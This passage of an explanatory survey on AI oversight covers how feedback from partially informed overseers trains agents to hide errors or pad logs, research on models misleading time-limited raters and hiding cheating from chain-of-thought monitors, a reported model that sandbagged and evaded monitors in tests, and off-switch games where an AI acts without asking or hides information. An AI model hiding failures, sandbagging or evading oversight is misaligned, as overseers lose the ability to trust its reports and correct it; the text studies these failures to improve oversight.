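The drivers are worth 1 and a successful CUDA installation is worth another 10. A failed one loses 5, or 6 if the agent hid the error, because the overseer dislikes hidden failures. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, either the agent stopped or it hid a failure. An overseer who finds these equally likely values such a log at ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − 6) = −2. The average returns are then:

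| After installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA, errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. Hiding them lowers the true return by 0.5 but raises the overestimation by 1.5, so the policy looks better by 1. The agent would learn to log its errors only if the overseer believed there was more than a 5/6 chance that a log with no mention of CUDA hides a failure.

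But a more suspicious overseer can cause overjustification. Suppose only one attempt in ten succeeds, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1. If the overseer is 90% sure that a log without CUDA hides a failure, they value stopping at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors logged is worth −2.5, and the overseer values it correctly. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the overseer rates a logged attempt above stopping.

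At these odds, training never favors stopping, however suspicious the human is. An attempt with hidden errors leaves the same log as stopping if it fails, and a much better log if it succeeds. The attempt therefore always looks better than stopping, even though it is worth −3.4.

### Needlessly long logs

In the second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the installer logs only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as skipping NumPy. The agent can also request a long log that records success, but the overseer would rather not read it. Success is worth 5, or 4 with the long log, failure is worth -1, and skipping NumPy is worth 0. Again, half of all attempts succeed.

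The apparent returns depend on the overseer's trust, meaning the probability they give to a successful installation when the log doesn't mention NumPy:

| Action | True return | Apparent return at 10% trust | Apparent return at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the default log | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Training produces an agent that writes long logs if the overseer's trust in a quiet log is below 30%, and one that skips installing NumPy if it is above. Training never leads the agent to use the default log, which is the best option, because skipping NumPy leaves the same log as a quiet success and can't produce a visible error.

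Lang and colleagues also trained small agents on feedback from simulated overseers, varying the overseer's beliefs and dislikes. The agents switched behaviour exactly where the algebra predicted in the CUDA example, and matched the predictions in all but four settings in the NumPy example. These runs confirm the calculation, but they don't show what real overseers believe when they read a log.

### What the choices cannot reveal

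Training might work better if the designer specified what the overseer sees and believes. The program could then search for a return function that explains the overseer's choices given those beliefs, but several functions may explain them equally well. The differences between these functions are the *return ambiguity*. More comparisons cannot reduce it, unlike Ellsberg's ambiguity about unknown odds, which more draws from the urn could narrow.

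Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ fits all the choices exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ.

Here c is a constant, and ker B ∩ im Γ is the return ambiguity. The matrix B contains the overseer's beliefs and turns the returns of runs into the apparent values of observations. Its kernel, ker B, is the set of changes to the returns that average out to zero for every observation. Γ turns the rewards of states into the returns of runs, and im Γ is the set of return functions it can produce. G′ must belong to both sets, so some set of rewards could produce this change, but the overseer's choices would never reflect it.

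In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the overseer thinks the two cases are equally likely, the program can add 100 to the return of one and subtract 100 from the other without changing the average. An agent trained on the altered returns might always suppress errors, even though it learned from a correct model of the overseer's beliefs.

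The NumPy example has no return ambiguity, even though a log that doesn't mention NumPy could mean success or skipping. Other runs, whose logs have only one explanation, determine the value of skipping. The overseer's rating of the shared log then determines the value of a success that produces that log, so here the program can't raise one return and lower the other.

As a proof of concept, Lang and colleagues trained agents with and without a model of the simulated overseer's beliefs:

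| Case | Best action | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the belief model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, 50% suspicion | Install, errors logged | Install, errors hidden | Install, errors hidden |
| CUDA, 10% success, 90% suspicion | Stop | Install, errors logged | Stop |
| NumPy, 90% trust | Install, default log | Skip | Install, default log |
| NumPy, 10% trust | Install, default log | Install, long log | Install, default log |

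The belief model led to the best action in three of the four cases, and standard RLHF did so in none. But both CUDA cases had return ambiguity, and the paper attributes the success in the second to luck, so the theory can explain only the two NumPy successes. The program also had the overseer's exact choice probabilities for every pair of runs, while a real program would have a limited number of choices from people who sometimes contradict themselves.

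### How much depends on the assumptions

In these experiments the program knew the overseer's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns, provided there is no return ambiguity. If there is, modelling the beliefs can lead to worse policies than ignoring the overseer's limited view. In one of their examples, this happens with some of the return functions that fit the feedback.

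The theory also assumes that the overseer doesn't know the agent's policy. If they knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly, the average apparent return would equal the true average. An overseer who knew that the agent always hid its CUDA errors would read every log without CUDA as a failure. They would then value hiding errors at 3.0, its true value, and logging them would score higher. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, since nobody knows the exact policy of a large model. General suspicion is a poor substitute for this knowledge, because a suspicious overseer also penalises an agent that was right to stop.

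Boltzmann rationality is unrealistic too, since people don't calculate expected returns over every run that could have produced a log. Lang and colleagues argue that people's real choices probably cause problems at least as bad, and give an example in which no pattern of choices leads standard RLHF to the best policy. In a version with pumps, a thorough repair is the best option but occasionally leaves the pump visibly broken. A patch is worse, but it looks the same from the outside as a successful repair and never fails visibly. The agent learns to patch every pump if the overseer's choices favour pumps that look repaired, and to leave them broken if the choices favour pumps that look broken.

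The theory is too optimistic about agents that write their own reports, because it assumes that what the overseer observes depends only on the state. As the paper points out, a system that manages somebody's savings could report that they are growing while they shrink. Such a system can affect what the overseer believes without changing anything else.

### Modelling what the overseer believes

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an overseer's beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw, because nobody forms a probability for every sequence of states that could lie behind a log with thousands of lines. Each feature has a true strength in each run, which may differ from the strength the overseer believes it has. The return is the sum of the true strengths, each weighted by how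 much the overseer values that feature. The overseer's rating is the same weighted sum, calculated with the believed strengths.

In one example, an overseer rates four blocks of code and notices no security flaws, although one block contains a flaw. The ratings contain no information about how much the overseer minds security flaws, so a return function that rewards flaws fits the ratings perfectly.

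A fifth block can fix this if the overseer notices its flaw and it otherwise seems the same as the block whose flaw they missed. If they rate the misjudged block at 5 and the new one at −3, a flaw must lower the return by 8. The program can then subtract 8 from the misjudged block's rating. In general, the return ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible run are weighted sums of the features the overseer believes they saw.

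However, the program needs the information that the missed flaw exists and that the overseer missed it. This is a serious limitation, because overseers most need help with flaws that nobody has found. Lang and Forré respond that the program doesn't need the overseer's exact features. It can use a larger model of beliefs that *covers* the true one, meaning the larger model can represent every combination of true returns and ratings that the true model can. If the larger model has no return ambiguity, the program can still infer the correct returns.

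They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, since researchers can translate some of those features into concepts people understand. The proposal is preliminary. Including more features makes the model more likely to cover the ones the overseer cares about, but it also adds weights to estimate, so the same ratings may leave more return ambiguity.

Designers can also reduce the need for a belief model by showing overseers more. Lang and colleagues mention combining many judgements based on partial views, which are easier to collect, with a few based on everything that happened. Another option is to let overseers question the system about what it observed. This requires a way to get truthful answers from a system that might score better by giving false ones, which Lang and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

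### Evidence from people and models

People misjudged AI systems in this way years before the theory existed. Lang and Forré describe a 2017 experiment in which overseers watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the ball and the camera, but the overseers thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded the robot. The robot had no representation of the camera or the overseers' beliefs, so this is a clear case of unintentional inflation.

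Language models can produce the same effect when overseers are short of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about long texts and 18.3% for programming problems. These people could in principle have checked everything they were shown, but they had limited time and skill. The theory still applies if the observation is defined as what the overseer takes in, rather than everything on the screen.

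Overseers may also notice less of the work the longer they supervise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill it requires. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads well, when an alert one might have studied it and rejected it. If developers train on those approvals, they reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. This makes later supervision even harder, since a smooth summary can hide a failure as effectively as discarding an error message.

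This position paper does not test the whole cycle, but it cites evidence for parts of it. In one study, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. In another, agents that couldn't complete a task concealed this from the people they worked for by reporting unsupported results, substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach, or fabricating files. The second study does not show that feedback based on partial views taught the agents to do this.

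People can also give bad feedback because they misjudge what will happen after they follow the system's advice. *RLHS* (2025) calls this *human misprediction* and distinguishes it from partial observability. Someone might read a whole conversation with an AI system, rate it highly, and then buy the unsuitable pump it recommended. Seeing more of the system's work wouldn't have corrected the rating, but asking again a month later might have.

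Mitchell and colleagues propose two checks that would help with hidden failures. An employer can plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the overseer catches, or compare the agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions. Results from the planted errors could also supply some of the data Lang and Forré's method requires, because they show which features an overseer tends to miss.

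### Chain of thought as another observation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the *chain of thought*, gives the overseer one more observation. In the CUDA example, an overseer who read a sentence about discarding the error message would know what a log without CUDA meant. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitoring program caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the chain of thought as well as the actions.

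However, the model itself writes the chain of thought that the human observes. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for chains of thought that revealed cheating, it learned to leave out the revealing text and often kept cheating. The penalty made the apparent return depend on the chain of thought, so training improved how the reasoning looked. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

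OpenAI has since reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was concealing messages inside ordinary-looking text.

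These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do more than what it tends to do. They also don't show that human feedback caused the change. OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flagging system relies partly on the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

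Other designs could make this channel even less useful. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' concern about Astra's looped design, which lets a model repeat internal computation without writing anything down. They worried most that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable. OpenAI says it still aims to preserve them for monitoring, but that developers also need ways to check a model that don't depend on reading what it writes.

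## When should an AI act alone, and when should it ask, if it and the human see different things?

An agent trained on an overseer's ratings may hide errors because its reward depends on how its work looks. An agent that received exactly the human's payoff would gain nothing by making its work look better than it is, but it would still have to decide when to act alone and when to ask permission. That is hard when each side knows something the other doesn't. For example, if only the AI has read a piece of code and only the human knows which computer will run it, neither can tell alone whether running it is a good idea.

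### Assistance games

An *assistance game* models a human and an AI that share one payoff, although only the human knows the preferences that determine it. The AI has to learn those preferences from her actions. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies the version in which each player also has its own partial view of the state. A player's policy depends only on that player's own observations and actions. A pair of policies is *optimal* if no other pair has a higher expected return.

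This is a *decentralised POMDP* (Dec-POMDP), in which several agents share a reward but not their observations. Each agent's best action depends on the state, on what the other has seen and on how the other will respond. A belief about the state is therefore not enough to plan from, and a planner has to choose the policies together. Even for a single decision, if the AI has three actions, the human has two, and each can receive any of ten observations, there are about 60 million pairs of policies.

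Finding an optimal pair is *NEXP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time, but they only suspect this for ordinary POMDPs. Emmons and colleagues point out that the game becomes an ordinary POMDP if the two players share everything they know, which probably makes it easier to solve.

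### The off-switch game

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it's off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues showed that uncertainty about what the human wants can remove this reason. In their game, the AI can take a proposed action at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human, who either allows the action or switches the AI off.

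For example, an AI might propose to replace a plant's old pump with a quieter one. This is worth 10 if the manager cares about noise and −6 if she doesn't, and the AI thinks the two equally likely. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 5, because the manager will approve the new pump only if she wants it. If u is the value of the action, the general rule is

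E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the AI's better choice without her. Waiting is strictly better whenever the action could be either good or bad.

Waiting can be better than acting even if the manager sometimes makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 5 − 8e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 0.375. But a more confident AI gains less from waiting for her. If it is 95% sure that she wants the new pump, acting is worth 9.2, and waiting for a manager who errs 5% of the time is worth 9.01.

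In this game the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the three choices and the shared payoff but gives each player a private observation.

### Deleting files

In their main example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI has some code for the job, and only the AI knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

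| Her version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails on the newer one.

If the AI always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she agrees. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

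The AI can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The human then knows from a request that the code is modern, so she agrees only if she has version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of policies does as well.

| Policy of the AI | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Never ask | 1/2 |
| Always ask | 1 |
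| Run legacy code, ask about modern code | 7/4 |
| Share all information with her first | 2 |

So an AI that wants exactly what a rational human wants may still bypass her off switch half the time. In one of those cases, when the code is legacy and the version is 2.0, she would have stopped the AI if she had known what it was about to do. The AI accepts that loss of 1 because acting alone also earns 3 on version 1.0, where she would have refused if asked.

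### When one side can decide alone

One player's observations are *redundant* if they add nothing about the state to what the other player's observations reveal. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always asks. If the human's are redundant, there is an optimal pair in which it never asks. The better-informed player needs to know everything the other knows about the state, but not the whole state. The original off-switch game is a special case of the first result, since the AI there has no private information.

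This might suggest that an AI will ask more often if the human learns more or the AI learns less. Garber and colleagues give counterexamples to both. In the first, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely kinds of code:

| Her version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the human can see only the first digit of her version. The AI should always ask, and she should agree only if she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI ran code A without asking, it would gain 1 on version 1.0 but lose 2 on version 1.1.

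Now suppose she can see the full version number. If the AI still always asks, she agrees on versions 1.1 and 2.0, and the average rises to 7/6. But now the AI can do better by running code A without asking. She already accepts code A on version 1.1, so the only case that changes is version 1.0, where running it gains 1. The average becomes 4/3, and the AI asks half as often as it did when she knew less.

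In the second example, an AI offers to fix all the bugs in a program and sometimes introduces new ones. The fixes are worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice programmer with few, some or many bugs, and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. When there are many bugs, an AI that can tell the three amounts apart fixes them without asking, since both kinds of programmer want that. It asks in the other two cases. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks when there are few bugs and otherwise goes ahead, because the gain of 2 for an expert with many bugs outweighs the loss of 1 for an expert with some. The average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

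In both examples, the better-informed pair gets a higher payoff. Free information never lowers an optimal pair's payoff, just as it can't hurt a single agent. But it can make requests more or less frequent, so the frequency of requests is a poor measure of how well an AI serves the human. The rule also depends on the human drawing the right conclusion from a request. If she ignores the fact that the AI chose to ask, extra information can lower the payoff, although the AI still asks less often in both examples.

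Letting the players talk beforehand also has mixed effects. If one player can report everything it sees, the other can make every decision. But when the number of possible messages is limited, increasing it may lead the AI to ask less. In one of the paper's games, the AI sees one of three situations, the third far more common than the others. Without messages, it always asks, and the average payoff is 7.5. With two possible messages, it acts alone in the common situation and asks in the two rare ones, using the messages to tell the human which one it is. The average payoff rises to 9.75. With three messages, it can go back to always asking, and the average payoff is 10.25.

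### Why a helpful AI might hide information

An AI can also affect what the human sees. Emmons and colleagues say that an action *interferes* with the human's observations if another action would have the same effects and reward but give her strictly more information. In simple cases, an AI that shares her goals should never do this. Suppose an AI is installing CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and half of all attempts succeed. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't. If the AI first turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success, for an average of 0.5. This AI reveals CUDA errors, unlike the agent that learned to suppress them for better ratings. The paper proves that if the AI has no private information, some optimal pair of policies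 for the human and the AI involves no interfering actions.

The AI's own private information can change this. Suppose the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the AI knows which will work with her other software. It can delete entries from the list but can't send her a message. If one of the four listed versions works, she picks it a quarter of the time from the full list, and every time if the AI has deleted the other three. In every optimal pair of policies for this game, the AI deletes entries.

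The shorter list contains less information on its own, but it shows a human who knows the AI's policy which versions work, something she couldn't have learned from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if the AI could replace its rule for some step with another that has the same effects but gives more information to a human who knows the policy. They prove that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies that doesn't interfere in this sense.

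This result is less reassuring if the human doesn't know the AI's policy. She still picks a version that works, but she may wrongly conclude that the missing versions don't exist. An overseer who finds lines missing from a log can't tell from that alone whether the AI was filtering out distractions or making its work look better than it was.

An AI may also interfere to find out what the human wants. Suppose she is choosing between two machines for a computing job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and slightly about the make of its ordinary processor. The AI doesn't know these preferences and will later choose a machine for her. If both machines on offer are built around ordinary processors, her choice reveals only her minor preference. The AI can learn her major preference by making one machine look like it is built around graphics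 processors, which gives her false information rather than only withholding some.

The two could avoid this with a code in which choosing the first machine means "I prefer graphics processors". This pair of policies would be optimal, but Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible because she would have to ignore which machine she prefers. If they can send each other messages freely, the two need neither the code nor the false label.

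The last reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a human has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The AI can show her the manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. If she follows the Boltzmann rule from the previous section with β = 1, she makes more mistakes when less is at stake:

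| What she reads | What seems to be at stake | Chance of choosing correctly | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 or 7 | 73% or 99.9% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

A human who never made mistakes would get 4 either way. The gain from hiding the manual is small, and it depends on this model of error, which the paper didn't test on people.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a human choosing among five products. She could see part of each product's value, and the AI might see another part. The AI could also hide products from her. When the AI had no private information, hiding products only lowered the average payoff. The more it knew, the more it gained by hiding some. If she chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to choosing for her.

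### A request that the human ignores

In the file-deletion game, requests carry no penalty and the human knows what they mean. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) drops both assumptions to show how shared goals can still lead to an avoidable accident. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from the top of a loaded rack. Its sensors show whether a shelf bracket is about to give way, which the human operator can't see from the floor. If the bracket is sound, the retrieval is worth 430 to her on average. If it is failing, there is a 70% chance that the stack topples (−1,000) and a 20% chance that the robot drops the item (−700), so the retrieval is worth −840 on average.

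The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the bracket is failing. Her average is therefore

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 49,

and she lets the robot go ahead. Asking her costs 100. If she decides only by this average, she will approve the retrieval even when the robot asks, and the robot would pay 100 for nothing. It therefore doesn't ask, even when it knows that the bracket is failing. Each is responding sensibly to what the other does, and the stack falls.

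They could avoid this if both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A request would then tell her that the retrieval is worth −840, and she would stop it. The robot doesn't know her preferences, however, and thinks there is a 50% chance that she is someone who would want the item retrieved anyway. Compared with never asking, the average gain is

0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

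For the actual operator, who does mind accidents, the average rises from 49 to 271.

She acts on an uninformative request only if she already thinks the chance of a hazard is above 430/1,270, or 34%. When requests are credible, her prior estimate no longer affects when the robot should ask. It should ask about a failing bracket whenever the chance that she minds is above 100/840, or 12%. But a request is informative only if the robot doesn't also ask about sound racks. If it asked every time, her average would return to 49, minus the penalty for asking, so an AI that asks about everything may be no safer than one that never asks.

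If the same rack stays in use, the operator can also learn from accidents, and in this example one retrieval is enough. Even a pick that looks normal at first is twice as likely with a failing bracket as with a sound one, so it raises her estimate of a hazard from 30% to 46%. But on average she loses 840 by learning this way. The robot can instead make a request that she will ignore this time but learn from before the next retrieval. Tong proves that this is better than acting alone forever if the chance that she minds is above 0.12/γ, where γ is the discount factor, but leaves open whether it is better than learning from accidents.

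### When both sides see the same state

Tong's model builds on *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), in which neither side has private information. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or check it. The human's check has an effect only if the AI asks. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the AI gains by switching from asking to acting in some state, the switch doesn't make the human worse off.

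The theorem assumes that the game is a *potential game*, in which a single function gives the amount either player gains by changing its own policy. It also assumes that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. Both assumptions hold if the players share their rewards, but the theorem is then trivial, since a gain for one is a gain for the other. If each player's reward may differ from a shared reward by up to κ at every step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 that is 400κ, so small differences in goals can matter a great deal over a long task.

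Overman and Bayati tested the game on a grid where an AI's usual route crosses lava that was not there when it learned the route. The human can recognise lava but doesn't know the way to the goal, so when she intervenes she picks a safe move at random. The penalty is 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and checking. The two players learned separately. Within about 2,500 rounds of training they stopped entering lava, and each was intervening on about 28% of steps.

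The theorem doesn't guarantee that outcome, as the costs for a single step into lava show:

| | Human trusts | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

If the AI acts and the human trusts it, neither can do better by changing only its own policy. This is the same trap as in the warehouse, and a theorem about changes by only one player can't rule it out. The paper also proves that if some safe pair of policies exists, there is a stable safe pair that needs as little oversight as possible, but the players still have to find it.

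On the grid, asking is worthwhile as soon as the human checks more than one time in 500, and she can learn where to check because she can see the lava. In the warehouse, an operator who minds accidents would have to stop the robot on at least 24% of its requests before asking became worthwhile. She also can't learn to check when the bracket is failing, because she can't see it and has only the robot's requests and the accidents to learn from.

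### How much rests on the assumptions

The games mostly assume that the AI and the human have the same payoff, but small errors in the AI's version of it can change which policy looks best. In the file-deletion game, if running legacy code on version 2.0 has a payoff of −4 for the human but the AI records it as −1, the AI will still run legacy code without asking. The true average payoff is then 1, whereas never running legacy code would give 5/4. Garber and colleagues point out more generally that the function an AI maximises may leave out some of what people care about, so a policy that is optimal in the game may be undesirable outside it.

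They also assume that both players know the game and each other's policies. In the file-deletion game, nothing is lost if the human thinks that the AI asks about all code, because the human would still make the same decisions. But in the warehouse, the whole gain of 96 disappears if the operator doesn't know what a request means.

Garber and colleagues attach no penalty to asking the human. If each request in the file-deletion game lowered the payoff by 2.5, asking about modern code would be no better than never asking. In practice, the penalty may also grow with the number of requests, as overseers tire.

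Optimal play is the least realistic assumption, for both the AI and the human. Nobody can compute optimal policies for large games of this kind, and Garber and colleagues acknowledge that suboptimal algorithms may behave differently. They also cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps ahead about what other players would do.

These papers don't measure how present AI systems behave with people. The closest is Overman and Bayati's test on 144 tasks in which an AI uses tools such as email and payment services. They report fewer safety violations after training, but a second language model played the human. So the results can't explain why a particular coding agent went ahead without permission or left something out of its summary. The agent may have had a reason like those in the games, or it may have been trained badly. Garber and colleagues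 also don't establish how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

The examples refute the general claim that an AI with the right goals will always ask. To measure whether a real agent's requests are informative, its users could have experts review a random sample of the actions it proposed, and compare the rate of harmful actions among those it asked about with the rate among those it didn't. If the two rates are about the same, the overseer can't use the agent's requests to tell which actions are more likely to be harmful.

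## Does a learned agent know what its actions do?

An AI that has to decide when to ask permission needs some idea of what its actions will do. An engineer can check whether the can-collecting robot has one by reading its program, which contains the probabilities α and β. A *learned system* gets its behaviour from training on data, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers together, and none of them is labelled as the probability that a pump will break. Yet the trained network may predict quite accurately what happens to a pump that runs dry, so it may have learned a transition model even though nobody programmed one into it.

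### One predictor, several uses

Knowing that a designer used model-free training doesn't settle the matter, because a single predictor can serve as both a policy and a transition model. Zhu explains that both can come from one joint distribution over actions and the observations that follow them. Suppose a plant's log has 100 entries that begin with low pressure:

| | Pressure recovers | Pressure stays low | Total |
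|---|---|---|---|
| Operator opens the valve | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Operator waits | 8 | 32 | 40 |

A program that learns to continue such entries learns all these proportions. If the text stops after "pressure low", the program continues with "opens the valve" 60% of the time, which makes it a policy. If the text stops after "opens the valve", it predicts a recovery with probability 54/60 = 90%, which makes it a transition model. It can also work backwards from a recovery to get a probability of 54/62 = 87% that the operator opened the valve. Zhu suggests that language models learn implicit versions of all three because their training text describes many actions and their consequences.

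The 90% figure may still be wrong for the program's own actions, even if the program predicts the log perfectly. If the operators opened the valve only when they could hear the motor running, and the log doesn't mention the sound, then opening the valve will help less often for a program that does so whenever the pressure is low.

### Working out the odds from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that a sufficiently general agent must have an internal model. They prove that anyone who can set such an agent enough goals can calculate the transition probabilities from its choices alone. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model, because the world is its own best model.

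A goal in the theorem is a list of things to achieve in order, and its *depth* n is the length of the list. A goal may also offer alternatives. The agent sees the state, the transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ limits how far it can fall short.

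Suppose somebody wants to know the probability p that a remote command clears a blocked pump. They give the agent an either-or goal. It can press button A and then have the command work *at most* k times in 50 attempts, or press button B and then have it work *more than* k times. After pressing a button, it can only keep trying the command, so its choice of button shows which result it is betting on. When k is small, "more than k" is the better bet. As k rises from 0 to 50, the agent switches from B to A when k is close to the number of successes it should expect, so dividing the value of k at the switch by 50 gives an estimate of p.

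If p is 0.5, the chance of at most 24 successes is 44% and the chance of more than 24 is 56%. At k = 25 the two figures change places. A perfect agent therefore switches at 25, and the estimate is 25/50 = 0.5. A less capable agent may switch too early or too late, but Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate p̂ is at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt adds two items to the list and the first button adds one, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. With p = 0.5 and a shortfall of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. But here the agent has to switch at exactly 25, because betting on the 44% result would give it only 80% of the best possible chance, and it needs 90%.

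The bound shrinks as goals get deeper, and at depth 401 it is half as large. The same bound of 0.075 holds even for an agent with a shortfall of 0.9, which may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of reaching its goal, if it keeps to that standard up to depth 901. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is perfect only at goals for the next step may reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is most likely to produce a given result. It would choose a command that works 60% of the time over one that works 50%, and would make the same choice if the first worked 90% of the time.

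Rare events are easy to miss. If a pump has a 1% chance of leaking oil each time it runs, even a perfect agent will bet on no leaks in 50 runs, because that happens 61% of the time, and the estimated leak rate will be zero. If a leak is worth −500, the 1% chance lowers the average value of each run by 5, which is enough to change the decision whether to run the pump.

### Agents that randomise or can't see the state

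Richens and colleagues assume that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. An agent that chooses at random can reveal less. If it tosses a coin between the two buttons every time, its choices reveal nothing, but its chance of success is always one half. That is at least half the best possible chance, so its shortfall is never above 0.5.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that randomising doesn't help an agent whose shortfall is below 0.5. With a shortfall of 0.1, for example, the agent must favour the more likely result whenever that result's probability is above 55.6%. Repeating each question can therefore still reveal roughly where the agent's preference changes. For p = 0.5 and 50 attempts, the guaranteed error bound rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

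Cifuentes also extends the result to hidden states, and it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. This is possible because the either-or goals have no deadline. After pressing the first button, the agent can act at random, and it will eventually issue the command 50 times to a blocked pump without noticing. The only decision that matters is which button to press first, and the agent needs the odds to make it.

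Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, because acting at random would no longer be the best policy. The result also requires goals that refer to the true state. If the goals refer only to observations, and every state produces the same observation, the best policy is the same whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody can recover them from the policy. Cifuentes leaves open how much can be recovered in less extreme cases.

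The condition about goals matters for real training. If no instrument detects oil in the water supply, training can't reward an agent for betting correctly on leaks, so its choices may not reveal how likely a leak is.

### How much the theorem assumes

The either-or goals resemble Savage's bets, which reveal what a person believes, whether or not the belief is true. Richens and colleagues recover the true odds because they assume the agent succeeds. An agent that wrongly believed the command worked 70% of the time would bet on more than 30 successes in 50. The real chance of that is 6%, so the agent would fail the theorem's requirement. If the requirement applies instead to the agent's chances of success under its own model, the same method recovers that model, even if it is wrong.

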